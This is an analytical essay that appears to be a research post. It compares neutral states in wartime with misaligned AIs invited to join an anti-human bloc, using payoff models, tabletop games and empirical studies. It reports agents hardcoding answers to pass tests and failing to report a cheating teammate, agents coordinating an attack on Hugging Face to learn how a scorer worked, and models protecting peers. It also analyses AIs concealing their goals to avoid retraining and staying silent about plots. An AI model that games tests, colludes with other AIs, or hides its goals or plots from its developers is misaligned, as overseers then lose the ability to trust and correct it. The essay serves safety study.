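| Other invited AIs that join | Bloc's chance without this AI | Join | Sit out |
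|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0270 | 0.0425 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.0330 | 0.0407 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.0370 | 0.0395 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.0390 | 0.0389 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.0410 | 0.0383 |

An AI does better by sitting out if none of the others join, and by joining if all seven others do. "All join" and "none join" are therefore both stable, because no AI gains by changing its choice alone. The AIs and their goals are the same in both cases, and only their expectations of each other differ. Small states were in a similar position when they waited to see which side would win, and some joined Germany in 1940 and 1941 once its victory looked likely.

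The full bloc in this example is fragile. If two of the eight members dropped out, each of the remaining six would have only five partners and would do better by leaving. Informers would make it more fragile, since each one would lower the bloc's chance of success and give the other members another reason to leave.

Better communication does not always favour the bloc either. Each invited AI gets 0.0410 if all of them join and 0.0425 if none do, so eight AIs that could talk freely and trust each other would agree to stay out. But if each member added 0.04 to the bloc's chance of winning, the full bloc would win 57 per cent of the time and each member would get 0.057. All joining and none joining would both still be stable, but the AIs would now prefer that all join. Fast and private negotiation would help them coordinate on this, as Ruthenis fears. His argument therefore depends on the full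 bloc being strong enough that its members do better than if none had joined.

### The tabletop exercise

Some researchers explore these questions in tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments, AI companies and the AIs themselves. In a comment on Manheim's post, one participant described a game in which all the AIs were misaligned. The AIs "basically refused to FOOM", meaning that they would not start a rapid cycle of building ever more capable AIs, because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences.

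The result fits Manheim's argument. Misaligned AIs need not be on the same side, because a misaligned successor endangers an AI with its own goals much as it endangers humans. By refusing to build one, the AI could give humans time, even if it cares nothing for them.

But the players were people imagining what an AI would want, and the only account of the game is a short comment that does not describe the rules or how often it ended this way. The AIs in the game declined to build a successor, which is a different choice from declining to join a bloc of existing AIs. They might have refused because they hoped to take power themselves later.

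Other commenters gave reasons why real AIs might not refuse. An AI could reason, as many human developers do, that a rival company's AI will go ahead anyway. The first AI might also be able to work out how to control a successor, even if humans cannot. Its developer could also train the refusal away.

Other games went differently. In one, an American AI stopped working on more capable systems until its developers put people it trusted in charge, but was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A player thought this game was unrealistic because the AI had started with fairly good values. In another, China tried to stop the race but had too little leverage over the United States, and the AIs won easily by exploiting the conflict between humans.

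## How far the comparison with states carries over to AI systems

Whether an AI would benefit from sitting out a conflict depends largely on what the winners would do to it afterwards. Small states had some influence over that. Germany would have lost troops and trade by invading Sweden or Switzerland, both countries announced their neutrality and kept armies to defend it, and Germany had more urgent campaigns to fight. Each of these protections would be harder for an AI system to get.

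### No territory of its own

A neutral army could at least inflict serious losses on an invader, but an AI runs on computers that somebody else owns. Its developer can shut it down, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and loses little beyond the work the AI was doing. An AI that had copied itself onto other machines would be harder to remove, but humans would hardly regard it as neutral.

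An anti-human bloc would have a harder job, because it would have to get past the people guarding the neutral AI's computers. The AI would therefore depend on humans for its best defence against the bloc. Norway was in a similar position in 1914, when many Norwegians counted on the British navy for protection, but Norway could refuse British requests and survive the consequences, whereas an AI that refuses its developer's requests may be shut down.

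Retraining has no close equivalent in the history of the five countries. After four years of German occupation, Belgians still wanted an independent Belgium. A developer can change an AI's goals by retraining it, so the original goals could be lost even if the system kept running. But the developer can also store the old version and restore it years later. Whether a misaligned AI would count that as survival depends on its goals.

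Switzerland was probably safe in 1940 because Germany needed its army elsewhere. Humans fighting a bloc of AIs would be short of time, and might likewise leave a quiet and useful system alone. But switching off an AI takes far less effort than invading a country, and people who had just uncovered one conspiracy might switch off every similar system as a precaution. The bloc might also fight on several fronts more easily than Germany did, since it could run more copies of its members wherever it had spare computers.

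### Leverage over the winner

Neutral states' other main protection was their usefulness to both sides. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that mutual benefit is enough to keep humans and AIs on good terms only while humans have leverage. This argument can be adapted to a neutral AI.

The model uses three quantities:

- *θ* is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure.
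- *γ* is the damage humans could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- *x* is the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

An AI that cares nothing for humans will agree to leave them that well off only if

*x* < (1 − *θ*) + *γ*

Here 1 − *θ* is how much the AI depends on humans, and *γ* is how much humans can hurt it. In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources ten times as productive when humans use them, humans need only a tenth of the resources. If humans cannot damage the AI, they can keep that tenth only while the AI depends on them for more than a tenth of its output.

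Even with that much leverage, humans may get less than they had before AI existed. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. A fight could then leave humans worse off, and so could a market in which AIs outbid them for land and energy.

Once humans have no leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni gives human welfare a weight *α* between 0 and 1 in the AI's goals, and *κ* is what the AI can produce from one unit of resources. When the AI no longer needs humans, *α* must be at least *κx* ÷ (*κx* + 0.63), where *x* is the share of all resources that humans need and 0.63 is human welfare before AI. If humans need a tenth of all resources, the minimum is 0.61 for *κ* = 10 and 0.99 for *κ* = 1,000. The scale is arbitrary, so the only meaningful result is that the minimum rises with *κ*.

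That rise depends on the AI always having a use for more resources, and it would stop if AI raised human productivity as fast as its own. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AIs will need humans less and have less to fear from them. AIs will likely need humans less once machines can build and run chip factories, but nobody knows when that will be. The result is therefore a good account of what usefulness can and cannot protect, but it is less reliable as a forecast.

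The same test applies to an AI that sits out, with the winner as the stronger party. Suppose the neutral AI needs 2 per cent of the winner's resources to keep running. If the winner took the neutral's computers, it would lose 1 per cent of its output because the neutral would no longer work for it, and another 0.5 per cent in the fight. The winner would still gain by taking them. If the neutral needed only 1 per cent, the winner would do better to leave it alone, so a neutral AI is safer from attack when its needs are modest.

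Sweden had strong leverage of this kind because Germany could not get certain grades of ore anywhere else. Other systems could usually replace an AI. Mohseni shows that when a buyer can get the same input from several identical suppliers, each supplier receives only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the buyer needs the input. Copies of one model are identical suppliers, and rival developers sell close substitutes. Suppliers can avoid this outcome by controlling the input jointly, but humans would probably see AIs that bargained together as another bloc.

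A victorious bloc might need neutrals even less. The Allies wanted Swiss help with Europe's recovery after 1945, but capable AIs could copy themselves to do a neutral AI's work. Mohseni draws a comparison with American horses and mules, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. The paper allows that a strong party may leave a weak one alone if it can get everything it wants elsewhere. That might save an AI with nothing worth taking, but every AI uses chips and electricity that almost any other AI could use.

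A winner might also fear that a neutral could become a threat, as Athens feared that Melos might one day side with Sparta. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several would survive, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that the leading AI would have a reason to disable any other that might later get in its way. In their simplest model, an attack succeeds if it takes less time than the target's lag behind the leader plus the time the target needs to build a defence. If the target is about 60 days behind, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3, the attack is almost certain to succeed. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, its chance of success is about 3 in 1,000.

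Neutral AIs would have better prospects if there were many AIs and none knew whether it was ahead. An attacker would have to defeat all the others, and a faster rival might strike while the attacker was still preparing, so each AI would have more reason to defend itself than to attack.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a weaker AI could keep itself safe by making concessions, because whatever it gave up would make the leader stronger and more tempted to attack later. Sweden's concessions gave it time, during which Germany grew weaker. An AI making concessions to a growing bloc could not count on the bloc weakening.

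### Hidden neutrality and the cost of silence

The five governments declared their neutrality publicly, and foreign attachés could watch their armies. A misaligned AI that declared itself neutral would be admitting that its goals differed from its developer's, which would give the developer a reason to retrain it. The AI is safer if it says nothing and keeps working, but then it looks the same as an aligned AI or a misaligned one that is waiting for a better moment to act.

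Humans can't reward an AI for staying neutral unless they know that it did. They could promise good treatment to every AI they didn't catch plotting, but that promise would also cover plotters who had escaped notice. The bloc of plotting AIs, however, knows which AIs it invited and which of them refused, so it might punish a neutral AI that humans may not know to reward.

An AI that knows about a plot against humans and says nothing also helps the plotters. They would need secrecy much as the German plan of 1914 needed Belgian railways, so the AI's silence would be close to granting them transit.

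The comparison is inexact. International law required neutral states to stop troops from crossing their territory, but not to warn one belligerent about the other's plans, and Swiss officers got into trouble for passing intelligence to one side. An AI, however, works for people who rely on it, and its silence about a plot benefits only the bloc of AIs behind it. A silent AI is therefore more like a non-belligerent leaning towards that bloc than a strict neutral.

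Another of Mohseni's results suggests how much silence could matter. If AIs that leave resources to humans grow more slowly than AIs that keep everything, the selfish ones will spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share the others give up. If the watchers are themselves AIs, selfish AIs are less likely to be detected as they become more common, so there is a tipping point. For example, if aligned AIs leave humans 20 per cent of their resources and the expected penalty starts at 50 per cent of a selfish AI's resources, selfish AIs take over once they exceed 60 per cent of the population. If a quarter of the watchers that would have reported them stay silent, the tipping point falls to about 47 per cent.

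### What models did when another AI cheated

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) offers some evidence on whether current models join, report or stay silent. It describes a controlled experiment with 420 teams, each made up of three agents running the same model and a fourth teammate that followed a script. Every agent got a short programming task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so no program that followed the instructions could pass all five. For example, a task might ask for the standard leap-year rule while a test required 1900 to count as a leap year.

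The instructions told each agent that it had already failed three times and should work alone and not discuss its task. In a third of the teams, the scripted teammate then posted that it had faked the answer to its own bad test and that everyone did this. In another third, it said that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report, and in the rest it said nothing.

The middle three columns show the percentage of agents that cheated. The last shows how many of those with a cheating teammate mentioned its misconduct in their final report to the user.

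| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate | Reported the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 | 20 or less |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 | 20 or less |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 or less |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 20 or less |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 | 20 or less |
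| All models | 63 | 56 | 66 | 30 |

The teammate's message had only a small effect overall, because several models always or never cheated. Among agents of the same model on the same task, a cheating teammate roughly doubled the odds of cheating, and an honest one cut them by about two-thirds. The message mainly affected models that had not yet decided what to do. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written the false answer into their programs before the teammate sent its message, and none of them read it.

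Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. Of those that cheated after the confession, 13.7 per cent described cheating as normal practice, compared with 3.4 per cent of those whose teammate stayed silent. One Kimi agent reasoned that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although the only evidence for this norm was one message from a teammate.

Of the 420 agents with a cheating teammate, 278 cheated, and at least 108 of the other 142 reported the teammate. At most 34 agents, about 8 per cent, sat out by doing neither. Telling agents that an auditor would read the team chat made no reliable difference to whether they reported.

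This experiment is weak evidence about whether misaligned AIs would act as a bloc. The teammate admitted to a minor cheat but did not ask anyone to join it, and most of the agents that cheated would probably have cheated anyway. Reporting also carried no risk, since the teammate could not retaliate. The experiment does show that when reporting is safe, some models readily tell a user about another AI's misconduct and others rarely do.

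In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

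The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the most common reason was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a payoff model in which each AI counts only its own gains would not predict.

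The incident counts against the idea that AIs will usually stay out of a risky joint project because they have no history together. But the 90 per cent figure does not show how a typical AI would respond to an invitation, because most of the agents on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat. The group was also working on a problem they shared, not trying to take power from humans.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested sometimes acted against its instructions to protect another model. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers thought this might reflect "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

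### Copies that choose alike

Both cases also suggest that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, no Claude agent cheated under any condition and every GPT-5.6 Sol agent did. The Hugging Face attackers mostly ran a single internal OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol accounting for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Their hundreds of decisions to join may therefore not have been very independent of one another.

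Each neutral European state had its own cabinet and could watch what happened to the others before committing itself. Copies of an AI model may not decide independently in this way. If a bloc invited eight copies that always made the same choice, either all eight would join or none would. They could reach whichever outcome was better for them without negotiating or trusting each other. They might therefore all stay out of a weak bloc or all join a strong one.

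Similarity to the plotters also endangers a neutral AI. In 1914 nobody would have punished the Netherlands for something Norway did, but humans who caught one copy of an AI plotting would have good reason to distrust all the others, including copies that had turned the bloc down or never heard of it.

Copies do not always behave identically, though. In the same experiment, 45 per cent of DeepSeek agents with an honest teammate cheated. Differences in their tasks or in what they had just read may be enough to make copies act differently, at least when the model has no settled tendency.

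### Advice to states and rules for models

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) also tested seven language models directly on balancing and bandwagoning. They gave the models 100 scenarios about alliances, with different countries in the main roles. In one, a rising power challenges the dominant one, and a nearby state must decide whether to resist the challenger or support it in the hope of a better place in the new order.

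Each scenario offered a choice between balancing and one alternative, which was bandwagoning in 36 scenarios, an aggressive bid for more power in 33, and buck-passing in 31. All seven models chose balancing more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random answers. The second choice was bandwagoning for some models and buck-passing for others.

If an AI applied the same preference to its own situation, it would side with humans against a threatening bloc. But the benchmark tests what models advise states to do. The models had nothing at stake and answered with a single letter. The definition of balancing also included a modest military build-up at home, so a well-armed neutral might count as balancing. Strict neutrality was not a separate option, and the closest option was buck-passing. The models also date from 2024, so the results are little evidence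 about current ones. Most weak European states hid in 1939, which differs from what the models advised.

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and these are more directly relevant to an invitation from other AIs. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model, Claude, to act as a "transparent conscientious objector" when it declines a task. Claude may keep its reasons private but should make clear that it is not helping. It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and should not pursue hidden agendas. The document also asks Claude to volunteer information a user would want, and not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request.

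A model that followed these rules would refuse to join an anti-human bloc. It would also find secret neutrality hard to justify, because the people relying on it would want to know about the plot. The rules therefore leave much less room for neutrality than the Hague conventions left for states.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's agents joined the attack in July despite this framework. The two Claude models in the cheating experiment behaved largely in line with Anthropic's rules, since they never cheated and usually told the user about the teammate that had. The experiment cannot show whether the rules caused this behaviour, or whether a misaligned AI would follow them.
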